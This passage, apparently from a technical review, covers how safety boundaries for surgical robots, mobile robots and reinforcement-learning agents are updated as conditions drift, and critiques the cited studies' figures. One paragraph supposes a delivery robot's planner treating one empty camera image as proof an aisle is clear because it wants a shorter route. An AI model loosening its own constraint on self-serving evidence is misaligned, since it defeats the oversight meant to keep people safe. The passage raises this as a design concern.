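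Three of the ten measures detected all eight changes, and the weakest detected five. No measure gave a false alarm in ten comparisons without a change, but the statistical test has a built-in false alarm rate of about 5%. A detector with that rate would give no false alarms in ten comparisons 60% of the time. Lee and Shim conclude that users can be highly confident nothing has changed when the method finds no drift. Whether they can depends on how many real changes the method misses, not on its lack of false alarms, and the weakest measure missed three of the eight.

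The size of the difference also didn't reliably reflect the size of the change. For the agent with fixed choices, the average Levenshtein distance was 2.65 without noise, 2.19 at the second noise level and 3.05 at the third. An alarm from this method is a reason to investigate, but a designer can't use it to decide how much to widen a margin.

The second test was CartPole, a standard simulation in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. Lee and Shim changed gravity or the length of the pole in 14 small steps. Two measures detected all 14 changes, while the plain Levenshtein distance detected eight. But they trained a new controller for each setting, which could also have changed the paths. A deployed agent would usually still be using its old controller when the physics changed, and the test doesn't show how well the method would work in that case.

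For a hard constraint, the greater difficulty is that the maze test changed the dynamics everywhere, whereas a wet patch beside a forbidden zone might affect only a few paths in a thousand. Lee and Shim leave such local changes to future work, along with changes in the rewards that define the agent's goal. They also don't report how many runs the method needs before it raises an alarm. If a robot had to complete 1,000 trips first, it could cross the wet patch many times.

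### Choosing a response under a budget

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues argue in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) that most monitoring ends with an alarm and does not specify how to respond. Their system, Drift2Act, monitors a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as medical images into categories. Drift2Act estimates whether the inputs have changed, their correct labels have changed, or only one subgroup has been affected. It bases this estimate on how far recent inputs differ from older ones, how uncertain the classifier is, and how well the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

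Drift2Act also has people label a random sample of recent inputs. It uses the errors in this sample to calculate an upper limit on the classifier's recent error rate. If the limit is 20% or less, the system keeps running and chooses a response that needs few resources. Otherwise, it hands cases to a person or another fallback and schedules a bigger repair.

Each response has a cost in arbitrary units. A label costs 0.05, handing over costs 0.3, a small adaptation costs 1, going back to an earlier version costs 1.5, and retraining costs 12. The system can buy 3,000 labels in total, each label arrives 50 steps after the input, and it must wait 800 steps between retrainings. Lamaakal and colleagues tested it on three streams of images. In one, from the Camelyon17 collection, the tissue images switch from one hospital to another:

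| Method | Cost | Steps to detect | Unsafe steps | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 22 | 46 | 210 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 18 | 3 | 74 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 35 | 9 | 96 |
| Drift2Act without the error limit | 18.7 | 19 | 7 | 98 |
| Full Drift2Act | 24.6 | 20 | 0 | 62 |

Full Drift2Act detected the change only two steps sooner than the alarm alone, so nearly all of its reported advantage comes from the response. The pattern was similar on the other two streams. With a budget of 1,000 labels instead of 3,000, recovery on the hospital images took 86 steps, and there were two unsafe steps.

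These numbers may be unreliable because they conflict with the paper's definitions. A step is unsafe if the error rate is above 20%, and recovery ends at the first step when the rate is back to 20% or less. A system with no unsafe steps should therefore recover in zero steps, but the paper reports 62. A recovery of 210 steps implies at least 210 unsafe steps, but the paper reports 46.

Drift2Act's published settings draw at most 64 labels at a time. Even if the classifier got all 64 right, the formula would put the upper limit at about 30%, so Drift2Act should hand over every case. It would need a much larger sample to run normally.

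The design is still a useful template because it requires the designer to list the possible responses, assign a penalty to each, and decide in advance which evidence justifies continuing. But the tests cover classification, where misreading one image doesn't change the next, and not agents, whose mistakes can change their surroundings. A robot that knocks over a shelf, for example, makes its own map out of date. An average error rate is also a weak basis for a hard constraint. The system would allow one wrong answer in five, which is far too many if each one results in a cut nerve.

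Averages are also slow to reflect sudden changes. Drift2Act samples from a window of 1,024 steps. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 50%, the average over that window would take about 340 steps to pass 20%, on top of the 50-step wait for labels. The upper limit would normally pass 20% sooner because it allows for sampling error, but an agent could still take many irreversible actions before then.

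### What detection misses

An agent gathers no readings from places it never visits, and a hard constraint keeps it out of the region whose boundary needs checking. If a robot's map marks an aisle as blocked, the robot will stay away and never learn that somebody has cleared it, so a false refusal can last indefinitely. The opposite error is more dangerous. If an aisle has been blocked since the robot's last visit, the map will show it as clear until the robot returns, however many checks the map has passed elsewhere. The designer can send a person to look, install a fixed camera, or widen each area's safety margin as its data ages.

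Some sensors share the model's error and so can't reveal it. Suppose a surgeon registers a patient with a bent pointer, which shifts the whole scan 2 mm to the left, and then checks a landmark with the same pointer. The reading is shifted by the same amount, so it matches the scan. A straight pointer would show the error. Similarly, a software agent that checks its list of protected folders against the index it used to make the list will find no errors. A useful second source must be able to fail independently of the first, so more readings from the same source won't help.

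The world can also change just after a check. A robot that drives at 1.2 m/s and takes one reading a second travels 1.2 m between readings, and a person can step into its path in that time. A CUSUM is particularly poorly suited to catching this, because it raises an alarm only after evidence has accumulated. Before an irreversible action, the agent should check the specific thing it is about to affect, as late as possible. If it can, it should also hold that thing still until the action is finished, as a surgeon does by clamping a patient's head.

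## Updating the model and moving the boundary

A detector can show that a model is out of date, but someone or something still has to correct the model and redraw the boundary. The new boundary can be wrong too, and the tool may be right beside it when it moves. A careful update has four steps:

1. Collect fresh data. In surgery this usually means an ultrasound or MRI scan in the operating room.
2. Realign the model. The software shifts, turns or bends the old scan until it matches the new data.
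3. Check the result on points that the realignment did not use, as near to the boundary as possible.
4. Move the boundary, and recalculate the margin from the error found in the check.

The check has to come before the boundary moves, because otherwise a bad realignment takes effect immediately. The margin also needs recalculating because the initial error it allows for is now the realignment error, which can be larger than the original registration error.

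### An update during one operation

*Brainshift correction using navigated intraoperative ultrasound informs intraoperative decision-making during glioma surgery* (Rai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps in an operation on a 31-year-old woman. Her tumour touched the area of the brain that controls movement. The corticospinal tract, the nerve fibres that carry movement commands to the spinal cord, ran behind the tumour. The team had mapped the tract with MRI beforehand.

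The surgeons took 3D ultrasound scans before opening the dura, after opening it and after removing the tumour. Each time, they laid the ultrasound image over the MRI scan, adjusted its transparency and compared landmarks. If the landmarks didn't match, the software shifted and turned the MRI scan to fit. The first scan showed a mismatch, which the team corrected. The correction still held after they opened the dura, so they left it unchanged.

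After the tumour was removed, the old alignment placed the tract in the middle of the cavity, where there was no tissue left. Realignment moved it to the cavity's edge. Electrical stimulation at the edge produced muscle responses, which supported the new position without relying on any image. An MRI scan after the operation also showed the tract at the edge.

This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the technique. Rai and colleagues state that the technique has no complications. That claim is too strong if a surgeon relies on the result, because a wrong realignment could move the tract on the screen away from its real position and lead the surgeon to cut the real tract.

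### Why a close fit still needs checking

*Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization* (Yang, Benson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem. When a pathologist finds tumour at the edge of a piece of removed tissue, the surgeon has to find the matching place in the wound and cut further there. By then the piece has shrunk and bent. Aligning it by only a few markers can leave its edges in the wrong place, so the software bends a 3D scan of the piece to match four beads and the whole outline of the wound.

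In tests on cadavers, the surface of the realigned piece averaged 2.4 mm from the surface of the wound in the cheek and 2.2 mm in the scalp. The errors at target points were larger, at 7.6 mm in the cheek and 3.7 mm in the scalp. As in the sinus measurements, the distance between surfaces does not capture sideways errors.

The system was still much better than current practice. Five surgeons and trainees missed the target by 21.4 mm on average when they had only a spoken description, and by 6.2 mm with the system. Yang and colleagues measured the error of each step separately, so a designer can see which step to improve.

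### How well realignment works in brain surgery

Gerard and colleagues collected results from several groups that realigned MRI scans using ultrasound. The table gives average errors at landmarks.

| Group | Patients | Stage | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | 4 | Before tumour removal | 7.22 mm | 1.73 mm |
| Gerard | 8 | Before tumour removal | 6.17 mm | 2.43 mm |
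| Iversen | 13 | Before tumour removal | 7.71 mm | 4.47 mm |
| Riva | 8 | Before opening the dura | 5.9 mm | 2.7 mm |
| Riva | 8 | After opening the dura | 6.2 mm | 4.2 mm |
| Riva | 8 | After tumour removal | 7.5 mm | 6.7 mm |

Xiao's group had the best result, removing 76% of the error. Their paper, *Nonlinear deformation of tractography in ultrasound-guided low-grade gliomas resection* (2018), reports four patients, although Gerard and colleagues count five. The group worked from stored scans after the operations, so no surgeon used the corrected images.

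Riva's group followed the same patients through surgery. Correction reduced the error by 54% before the dura was opened, 32% after it was opened and 11% after the tumour was removed. The last improvement was not statistically significant. The corrected scan at that stage still had an average error of 6.7 mm, about two and a half times the error after the first correction.

The averages also include some poor corrections. In Iversen's 13 patients, the median error after correction was 2.7 mm, well below the mean of 4.5 mm, so a few patients must have had much larger errors. The surgeons judged the system accurate enough to guide tumour removal in nine of the 13. Prada's group reported more consistent results in 58 operations, with errors below 2 mm in 42 and below 3 mm in the rest, but did not give details for each patient.

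An update can make a model worse. In one comparison by Frisken's group, the average error at landmarks rose from 3.1 to 3.6 mm after correction with thin-plate splines, a method that bends an image smoothly so that chosen points match. The bending is least reliable far from those points, where a method based on the physics of brain tissue did better.

The risk is greatest when the original error is small. Ille and colleagues reported that deep nerve fibres shifted by an average of 1 mm. With a shift that small, a realignment with an error of 2 mm would make the model less accurate. The team should therefore measure the check points before and after the realignment, and reject the update if the match gets worse.

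### Why correction gets harder after tissue is removed

Before surgeons remove any tissue, much of the error comes from the original registration, and software can correct it by shifting and turning the whole scan (rigid correction). After they remove tissue, the remaining brain bends and spreads in several directions. *Intraoperative ultrasound in brain tumor surgery* reports that hospitals mostly use rigid correction, which can partly account for a shift in one direction but not for this deformation.

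Software that bends the image usually relies on each point in the old scan having a matching point in the new one. The removed tumour has no match, and if the software forces one, the image can wrongly show healthy tissue pulled into the cavity.

*A Systematic Review on Data-Driven Brain Deformation Modeling for Image-Guided Neurosurgery* (Assis, Galvin and colleagues, 2026) describes several remedies. Some software outlines the cavity and ignores it. A program called DIRAC finds the missing tissue by following each point from the old scan to the new one and back. If a point doesn't return to where it started, the program treats the tissue there as missing or changed and leaves it out of the comparison. DIRAC came first in one round of a 2022 competition to match brain scans from before surgery with follow-up scans.

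Leaving out unreliable spots prevents some large errors, but many of those spots are at the edge of the cavity, where the surgeon is working. The software has to estimate movement there from tissue further away, so a boundary near the cavity needs a wider margin than one elsewhere.

Errors can also build up over a series of updates. Riva's group aligned the first ultrasound scan with the MRI scan, then aligned later ultrasound scans with the first one, so any error in the first alignment carried over into the later ones. If each of nine updates in a chain adds an independent error of 1 mm, the typical total is √9 × 1 mm = 3 mm. If all nine errors are in the same direction, the total is 9 mm.

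Most of the evidence comes from stored data. Gerard and colleagues warned in 2021 that researchers kept testing new methods on the same public collections, which held about 50 cases, some of them nearly a decade old. Many methods also needed different settings for each collection. Assis and colleagues reviewed 41 later studies and still found few tests on data from a different source. The best methods have errors of up to about 2 mm on two older collections (37 patients in total), but 3 to 5 mm on a newer one with 114 patients. The matching tasks differ somewhat, but a designer shouldn't assume that errors will stay within about 2 mm in a new hospital.

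Most of the programs also produce a single answer with no estimate of its reliability. Assis and colleagues describe a few that predict the remaining error at each point in the image. If such predictions proved accurate on new patients, software could use them to vary the margin along the boundary.

### Boundaries that follow moving tissue

Some virtual fixtures update continuously. *Touching the tumor boundary*, the breast surgery study mentioned earlier, tested one that keeps a cutting tool out of a tumour, because cutting into the tumour may leave some of it behind. An operator outlines the tumour on about 15 ultrasound slices, and the software wraps a surface around the outlines. A tracked needle in the tumour lets the software move this surface with the tumour as the breast moves. The needle shows the tumour's position but not whether its shape has changed, so the researchers assume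 that it deforms little.

The fixture begins to push back 4 mm from the recorded surface. The researchers chose that distance to meet a clinical standard of 2 mm and cover a tracking error of 1 to 2 mm. A constraint of this kind holds only if the robot can push as hard as the user. This robot could push with at most 3.3 N, about the weight of a 330 g object, so a determined user could probably have pushed through the fixture.

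Six people removed artificial tumours from blocks of gel wax, with and without the fixture. They were two medical trainees, a radiologist and three trainees in engineering or computer science. Everyone had the same on-screen guidance in both conditions and practised on four blocks before the final pair. The tumours glowed under ultraviolet light, so the researchers could see any tumour left behind.

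| Final round | With fixture | Without fixture |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| Share of the block removed | 17.5% | 15.2% |

Two of the six users left clearly less tumour behind with the fixture. One removed the whole tumour both times, and the other three had similar results with and without it. On average, users found the task less mentally but more physically demanding with the fixture. They also took longer, partly because they felt for the boundary before cutting. The researchers judged the remaining tumour by eye, and six users are too few to establish a benefit, but the study shows that a boundary can follow a moving target and still be usable.

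Other systems track the tissue's surface with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each visible point. *Dynamic Virtual Fixture Generation Based on Intra-Operative 3D Image Feedback* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a fixture in which every point on the surface repels the tool, more strongly as the tool gets closer. The software adds up the forces from nearby points, so it needs no earlier scan or model of the body. In a test on a mannequin, the fixture kept the tool at least 35 mm from the surface.

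The camera system supplied 100 images a second, while the robot calculated forces 1,000 times a second, so the software reused the last image until a new one arrived. This is reasonable for a hundredth of a second, but if the camera froze, the boundary would freeze too, and the robot would go on calculating forces from it. The software should therefore limit how old the last image can be.

The mannequin didn't breathe, so Shi and colleagues added the movement to the data artificially. In a real operation, the tool would hide some of the tissue from the camera, often the tissue right beneath its tip. The test avoided this major practical problem, which they leave to future work.

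Shi and colleagues also tested a second fixture that guides the tool towards a planned entry point. With both fixtures on, six volunteers placed the tool with an average error of 0.50 mm, against 1.33 mm without help. These averages imply a reduction of 62%, although the paper's abstract gives 50%. The result is good evidence for the guidance but is little help in judging how well the forbidden region protects moving tissue.

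Cui and Rodriguez Y Baena (2023) did use a moving object in *Proof of Concept Implementation of Forbidden Region Dynamic Active Constraints*. A water pump made a silicone model of the aorta, the body's largest artery, pulsate under a camera that recorded ten images a second. The software fitted an earlier scan of the model to each image. When the tool came within 8 mm of the surface, the software calculated a force to move the tool away.

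In Cui and Rodriguez Y Baena's experiment, the tool entered the forbidden region and the system moved it out, which shows that the system responds to a breach but not that it prevents one. They take the tool's average distance of 13.28 mm from its target point, on a planned path above the artery, as evidence of safety because it is more than 8 mm. But this measures distance from a point on the path, not from the artery, and an average can't show that the tool never came too close.

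### Barriers rebuilt from a live map

A mobile robot can often skip realignment because it can detect the obstacles it has to avoid and rebuild the boundary from scratch. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a fast way to do this in *Online Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions with Local Occupancy Grid Maps*. The robot divides the area around it into a grid, marks each square as occupied or free, and then uses the steady-state heat equation to turn the grid into a control barrier function h.

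The software sets h to −a at the edges of obstacles, as if they were cold, and to b at a chosen distance δ from them, as if it were warm there. Each square in between takes the average value of its four neighbours. Near a long, straight wall, h therefore rises evenly from −a to b and reaches zero at a distance of

δ × a / (a + b)

With δ = 0.5 m and a = b = 1, the boundary is 0.25 m from the wall. Raising a to 3 moves it out to 0.375 m. One function covers all the obstacles, whatever their number or shape, and the software can calculate it for a 200-by-200 grid in milliseconds.

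Rebuilding the boundary so often removes most of the error that comes from old data, but it doesn't keep the robot safe in every case. The standard guarantee requires the robot to start where h is positive. If a new map shows that a trolley has rolled closer, h at the robot's position can drop below zero in one step, and the guarantee no longer applies. The method by Zarabini and colleagues avoids such jumps by phasing each scan in and out, but its margins are wider.

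Zhang and colleagues also assume that the robot always knows its own position precisely. A map of occupied squares contains only physical obstacles. If a manager has closed an aisle because of a chemical spill, the camera may show an empty floor, and a boundary built only from the live map will let the robot in. The software has to store such restrictions separately and add them to every new map.

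Surgeons have this problem much more often, because they can't see many of the structures they protect. A camera shows the surface of the brain but not the nerve fibres below it. The team has to take the fibres' position from the old scan, so it can't avoid realignment.

### When a moving boundary pushes the tool

Many virtual fixtures behave like a spring. The further the tool goes past the boundary, the harder the robot pushes back:

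F = k × d

where d is the distance past the boundary and k is the stiffness. If k is 2 N/mm and an update moves the boundary 3 mm past a tool that is holding still, the robot suddenly pushes the tool with 6 N. That is nearly twice the greatest force available in the breast surgery study. The push is away from the protected structure, but there may be another one on the other side.

The energy comes from the robot. If a surgeon pushes a tool 3 mm into a fixed boundary, the surgeon does the work, and the spring can at most give it back. When the boundary moves instead, the robot supplies

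½ × k × d² = ½ × 2 × 3² = 9 N·mm

or 0.009 joules. This seems tiny, but if nobody held the tool and its moving parts weighed 0.5 kg, it would leave the forbidden region at about 0.19 m/s, fast enough to cross 10 mm of tissue in a twentieth of a second.

The software could move the boundary gradually, for example at 0.5 mm a second. The force would then build up more slowly, giving the surgeon time to react, but for six seconds the robot would be enforcing a boundary despite evidence that it was wrong.

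Bowyer and Rodriguez y Baena (2014), in *Dynamic frictional constraints in translation and rotation*, propose a fixture that works more like a brake. It resists unsafe movements and can redirect the surgeon's effort in a safer direction, but it never adds energy. They prove this property, called passivity, and extend the method to control the tool's angle as well as its position. In their experiments, people performed a task in a moving environment significantly better with this fixture than without help, and better than with friction that doesn't redirect effort.

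A frictional fixture acts as a brake, so it can't move a stationary tool. If the boundary moves 3 mm past the tool, the fixture can stop the surgeon from going deeper, but the surgeon has to move the tool out. Cui and Rodriguez Y Baena used a fixture of this type, but they replaced the surgeon with a controller that turned the calculated force into movement. Their test therefore doesn't show whether a person would respond in time.

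Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic virtual fixture on the Euclidean group for admittance-type manipulator*, let the robot move the tool. Their fixture tracks a changing surface and cancels the surface's movement relative to the tool, while the surgeon controls movement in the permitted directions. They tested it on a simulated sphere that changed shape like a beating heart. This can protect tissue that moves too fast for a person to follow, but a tracking error causes unwanted tool movement.

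The choice depends on whether the tool is safe when it holds still. If tissue drifts a few millimetres an hour, a surgeon has time to withdraw the tool, and a brake avoids sudden pushes. On a beating heart, the heart wall may strike a still tool at the next beat, so the robot may have to move the tool.

### When to update

A system can update continuously, on a schedule, or when a detector raises an alarm.

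| Timing | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | The boundary moves in small steps | Nobody can check each update by hand |
| Scheduled | The team can prepare and check each update | The world may change between updates |
| Triggered | Work stops only when there is evidence of a change | A missed change means no update |

The interval between updates also affects how hard the boundary pushes. If tissue moves at 0.1 mm a minute, an update every five minutes moves the boundary 0.5 mm each time. With the stiffness used above, the new boundary pushes a tool at the old one with a force of 1 N. If the team waits half an hour, the boundary moves 3 mm and the force is 6 N.

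Frequent updates are not always possible. An MRI scan during surgery takes so long that teams usually do only one, near the end of the planned tumour removal, according to Assis and colleagues. That scan can reveal tumour left behind, but it comes too late to correct the boundary for most of the operation. By 2018, only 43 centres in the United States and 25 elsewhere had installed the equipment. Ultrasound is cheaper and quicker to repeat, but the images are harder to interpret.

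Nobody has established how often surgeons should update the model. Gerard and colleagues ask whether live ultrasound could replace the old MRI scan altogether. Some experienced hospitals already use the realigned scan only for general orientation and rely on live ultrasound to look for remaining tumour.

A study by Liang's group suggests that the old scan still helps. Surgeons removed all of the visible tumour in 22 of 26 patients when they combined ultrasound with MRI, but in only 6 of 19 with ultrasound alone. However, the group looked back at past cases, so the patients or the surgeons' experience may also have differed.

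Rai and colleagues' approach is to check at each stage of the operation and correct only a mismatch. This is a sensible compromise because brain shift depends more on the stage than on elapsed time. A warehouse could do the same by checking its map after each delivery, with a maximum time between checks in case something moves without a delivery.

### Who may loosen a boundary

An update can tighten a boundary by forbidding something that was allowed, or loosen it by allowing something that was forbidden. Loosening a boundary by mistake creates false permissions, which are usually far worse than the false refusals created by mistaken tightening.

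Let L be the loss if the agent enters a region that is really dangerous, and G the gain from letting it use a region that is really safe. If p is the probability that the region is dangerous, opening it is worthwhile only if

p × L < (1 − p) × G, or p < G / (G + L)

If L is 1,000 times as large as G, p must be below about 0.1%. So a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify closing a region, but reopening it requires more than 99.9% confidence that it is safe. Few designers can measure L and G precisely, but the calculation shows why the same scan can justify tightening a boundary without justifying loosening it.

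Software can apply this rule by keeping the old boundary alongside the new one until somebody has checked the update. In the meantime, it uses

h = min(h_old, h_new)

which allows an action only if both boundaries allow it. In the nerve example, the tip has to stop at the 48 mm mark. If a new scan puts the nerve 5 mm closer, the limit moves to 43 mm at once. If the scan puts the nerve 3 mm further away, the limit stays at 48 mm until a separate check confirms the change, and only then moves to 51 mm.

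Most real updates both tighten and loosen the boundary. When tissue moves sideways, the boundary has to tighten on one side and loosen on the other. In Rai and colleagues' patient, a fixture based on the old alignment would have protected an empty part of the cavity and could have left the real tract exposed at its edge. Enforcing the old and new boundaries together would have protected the tract immediately. The surgeon would have had to wait for the check before the fixture let the tool back into the empty space, but that delay would have done little harm.

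If nobody finishes the checks, old forbidden regions accumulate with every update until the agent has no room to move. The method also doesn't suit tissue that moves back and forth, because a person can't approve a looser boundary at every breath. For such tissue, the designer can approve a range in advance. If the chest moves 5 mm over several normal breaths, the software may move the boundary within those 5 mm by itself, but needs a person's approval to loosen it further.

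The agent that the boundary blocks should not supply the only evidence for loosening it. A delivery robot's planner may treat one camera image with no visible obstacle as proof that an aisle is clear, because that gives it a shorter route. A second sensor or a person who can see the aisle should confirm that it is clear before the boundary is loosened. In surgery, the surgeon whose movement the fixture blocks is often also the person best able to judge the anatomy. The surgeon can still authorise the change, but the evidence should include a test that could prove the surgeon wrong, such as electrical stimulation of the nerve. For a large change, a second member of the team should confirm the result.

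Requiring stronger evidence to loosen a constraint than to tighten it is a sensible default only when refusing an action does little harm. Blocking the thrust reversers was dangerous on the A320 at Warsaw, and so was keeping the gas vent closed at Moerdijk. In such systems G can be as large as L, so the designer needs good evidence for a change in either direction. Even in the breast surgery study, a stricter boundary around the tumour would have meant removing more healthy tissue.

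## Constraints that a learned model produces or adjusts

Some researchers train software to work out a constraint from data, or to adjust one as conditions change, because a new measurement isn't always enough to update a constraint. A surgeon can see from a new scan how far a nerve has moved, but a driver has no comparable way to measure how much distance is safe in today's traffic.

Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase its expected total reward. Safe versions usually add a second number, the cost, and limit its total. For example, a simulated running robot might earn reward for distance and incur a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez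 and colleagues (2026) point out that safe methods generally assume the environment doesn't change.

### Why one fixed rule may not be enough

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and starts to brake after a quarter of a second. It needs 30 m to stop on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 m/s², and 55 m on a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 m/s².

Requiring 35 m of clear road is safe on a dry road but dangerous on a wet one. Requiring 60 m is safe on both, but in dense traffic the car may never find a gap that long to merge into. The designer could set a different distance for each condition, but then the software has to detect which condition applies.

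### Forecasting the conditions of the next drive

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The method divides driving into episodes, each a single short drive, and summarises the conditions of each episode in a list of numbers called its context. The context should reflect conditions such as traffic density, how aggressively others drive and sensor noise.

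1. Infer the current context. A neural network reads the first few states and actions of the episode and produces the list, typically 8 to 32 numbers long.
2. Forecast the next contexts. A second network uses the contexts of recent episodes to predict those of at least the next ten, with an estimate of its own uncertainty.
3. Calibrate the uncertainty. The software compares earlier forecasts with the contexts it later inferred, and draws a region around each new forecast that should contain the true context with a chosen probability.
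4. Predict a cautious clearance. Clearance is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. A third network predicts a low estimate for at least ten time steps ahead, which the real clearance should rarely fall below.
5. Filter the actions. The software simulates many sequences of steering, throttle and braking. It keeps those whose cautious clearance stays above a small margin, even for the worst context it can find in the region. From these it picks the sequence with the best progress and smoothness, and if there are none it uses a fallback such as braking.

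The third step uses conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose the software has recorded the errors of 19 forecasts and is about to make a twentieth. If nothing distinguishes the new forecast from the old ones, each of the 20 errors is equally likely to be the largest. The new error has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all the others, so a region that extends from the forecast by the largest recorded error should contain the true context 95% of the time. With 99 recorded errors, the software would use the 95th smallest for the same guarantee.

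This works for any distribution of errors and any forecaster, although a bad forecaster gets a wider region. It requires the new error to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A changing world can easily break this condition. If the roads have become icier since the software recorded its errors, the new error will tend to be near the top of the ranking, and the region will be too small. Tomashevskiy's software recalculates the region from recent episodes, which helps with slow drift but not with a sudden change.

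The method's overall guarantee is also weaker than that of a hard constraint. Let α be the probability that the true context lies outside the region, and q the probability that the real clearance falls below its cautious estimate at any one step. If both are calibrated correctly and the filter finds an allowed action, the clearance stays above the margin for n steps with probability at least

1 − α − n × q

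When α and q are both 5% and n is 10, the guaranteed probability is only 45%. Raising it to 99% would take values such as α = 0.5% and q = 0.05%. Even then, it would fall to 90% over 100 steps, because each block of ten steps adds another 1% of risk.

### Results in simulated driving

Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a motorway. He used two standard learning algorithms and trained each three times with different random seeds. The table shows the averages when the context had a 30% chance of changing between episodes.

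| Constraint | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Adjusted to the current context | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| With forecasts, uncalibrated | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

The fixed constraint prevented more than half of the collisions, and adjusting it to the context prevented more than half of the rest. Forecasting by itself added little. The difference between 2.74% and 2.03% could be chance, since Tomashevskiy used few training runs and gives no measure of spread for these two variants. Calibration cut the rate by about 90%.

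The minimum distance also fell, even though the method is supposed to protect clearance. With the full method, cars came closer to other vehicles than they did with no constraint, in this test and in eight of the ten combinations of algorithm and rate of change. Tomashevskiy treats this as a trade-off between clearance and mobility. The trade-off may be reasonable if the software correctly identifies when a small gap is safe, but it leaves less room for error when the software is wrong.

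The method also assumes that the context stays constant within an episode, so the test doesn't cover rain that starts halfway through a drive. The published filter isn't fully consistent with this assumption, because it checks the clearance several steps ahead in the current drive against contexts forecast for later drives. If forecasts are less certain further ahead, some of the benefit attributed to calibration may come from extra caution.

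Tomashevskiy also reports results on three road layouts that the software had not been trained on, but two rows of the table seem to be swapped. The "highway" row gives collision rates of 11.76% without the constraint and 0.34% with it, which are exactly the averages of the ten merging results elsewhere in the paper. The "merge" row gives 14.76% and 1.88%, which don't match those results. If the labels are swapped, the constraint reduced collisions on the unfamiliar highway layout by 87%, not 97%, and that was its weakest result. The reductions on the other two layouts, an intersection and a racetrack, were 92% and 96%.

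### Constraints that adapt while the agent keeps learning

In continual reinforcement learning, the agent keeps learning after deployment. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests a method for this setting called LILAC+, which combines three constraints and blocks any action that breaks even one of them.

The first constraint adjusts distances and speeds to the current and predicted context. The second compares how fast the context is changing with how fast the agent has recently adapted, and tightens the limits if the agent can't keep up. The third divides a total safety budget among the remaining steps. The simplest version divides it equally, so an agent with a budget of 6 and 60 steps left may use at most 0.1 at the next step.

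A budget is a poor basis for a hard constraint. If the agent in this example uses none of its budget in the first 30 steps, the 6 units have to cover only 30 more steps, and the per-step limit doubles to 0.2. The constraint has loosened although nobody has learned anything new about the world. This may be acceptable when the constraint limits wear on a tyre, but not when it sets a distance from a nerve.

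Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on the same merging task under strong changes, with 30 runs from ten seeds. The average number of violations was 165.10 with no constraint, 4.76 with a fixed one and 1.55 with LILAC+. Reward fell from 177.56 with no constraint to 119.48 with the fixed one and 109.70 with LILAC+.

The fixed constraint therefore removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed about two-thirds of the rest but reduced the reward by 8%. In the September tests, the fixed constraint prevented only 62% of collisions. The two studies measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the advantage of an adaptive constraint depends on how good the fixed alternative is. LILAC+ also read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so its results don't show what happens when the software misjudges them. The September method has to infer the context, which is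 closer to real use.

An agent that keeps learning can also forget what it learned earlier. Coursey and colleagues compared eight algorithms on simulated robots that lost and regained limbs, and seven of them on a robot arm that had to work around a coffee mug without tipping it. Their method, Safe EWC, subtracts safety costs from the reward and discourages changes to the parts of the neural network that mattered most in earlier tasks. On a two-legged running robot, it had the lowest safety cost and forgot relatively little. On the robot arm, its safety cost was 78% lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, but it completed only 14% of tasks, while ordinary reinforcement learning completed 89%.

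The study treats safety as an average cost to keep low rather than a limit that must never be broken, and three of the eight algorithms ignore safety costs. The researchers told the agents when each task changed. The forgetting scores measure lost task performance, not lost safety. The study therefore gives only indirect evidence about whether an agent would forget a constraint, but it is a good reason to store hard constraints outside the network that keeps learning.

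### Safety filters inside a learned world model

Some harms are easy to see but hard to write as a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that picks up an open bag of sweets. A person can tell from a photograph that sweets have spilled, but writing an equation for every movement that causes a spill would be very hard.

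They trained a world model on 1,300 recordings of a robot arm and the bag, 150 of which showed spills. The model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, its latent state, and predicts how an action will change that list. People labelled the images that showed a spill, and a classifier learned to give those states a negative score. The software then calculated a safety value V for each state z:

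V(z) = min( score(z), best V that any action can reach next )

Suppose the bag currently scores 0.6 because nothing has spilled, but the robot has pulled it up so sharply that even its best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2. The current state's value is then also −0.2, which indicates that a spill is coming. To prevent spills, a safety filter has to step in earlier, while the value is still positive. In practice, the software learns an approximation of V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill more sweets during this training.

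Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter with a controller trained on unsafe demonstrations. They report 63.6% fewer runs with a spill, which corresponds to a fall from 11 to 4 in 15 runs. The filter barely interfered with a well-trained controller. But they state that even a perfect solution would be safe only with respect to the data used for training. In one test, they trained a world model on data from a car that never turned right. The filter then treated positions as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right, which is a false refusal.

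*AnySafe* (2025) makes such filters easier to update when the definition of harm changes. Its training treats any image in the data as a possible example of failure, so a user can give the filter a new constraint while the robot is running. The filter still depends on the same world model, so it can't compensate for wrong predictions.

### Detecting states the model doesn't know

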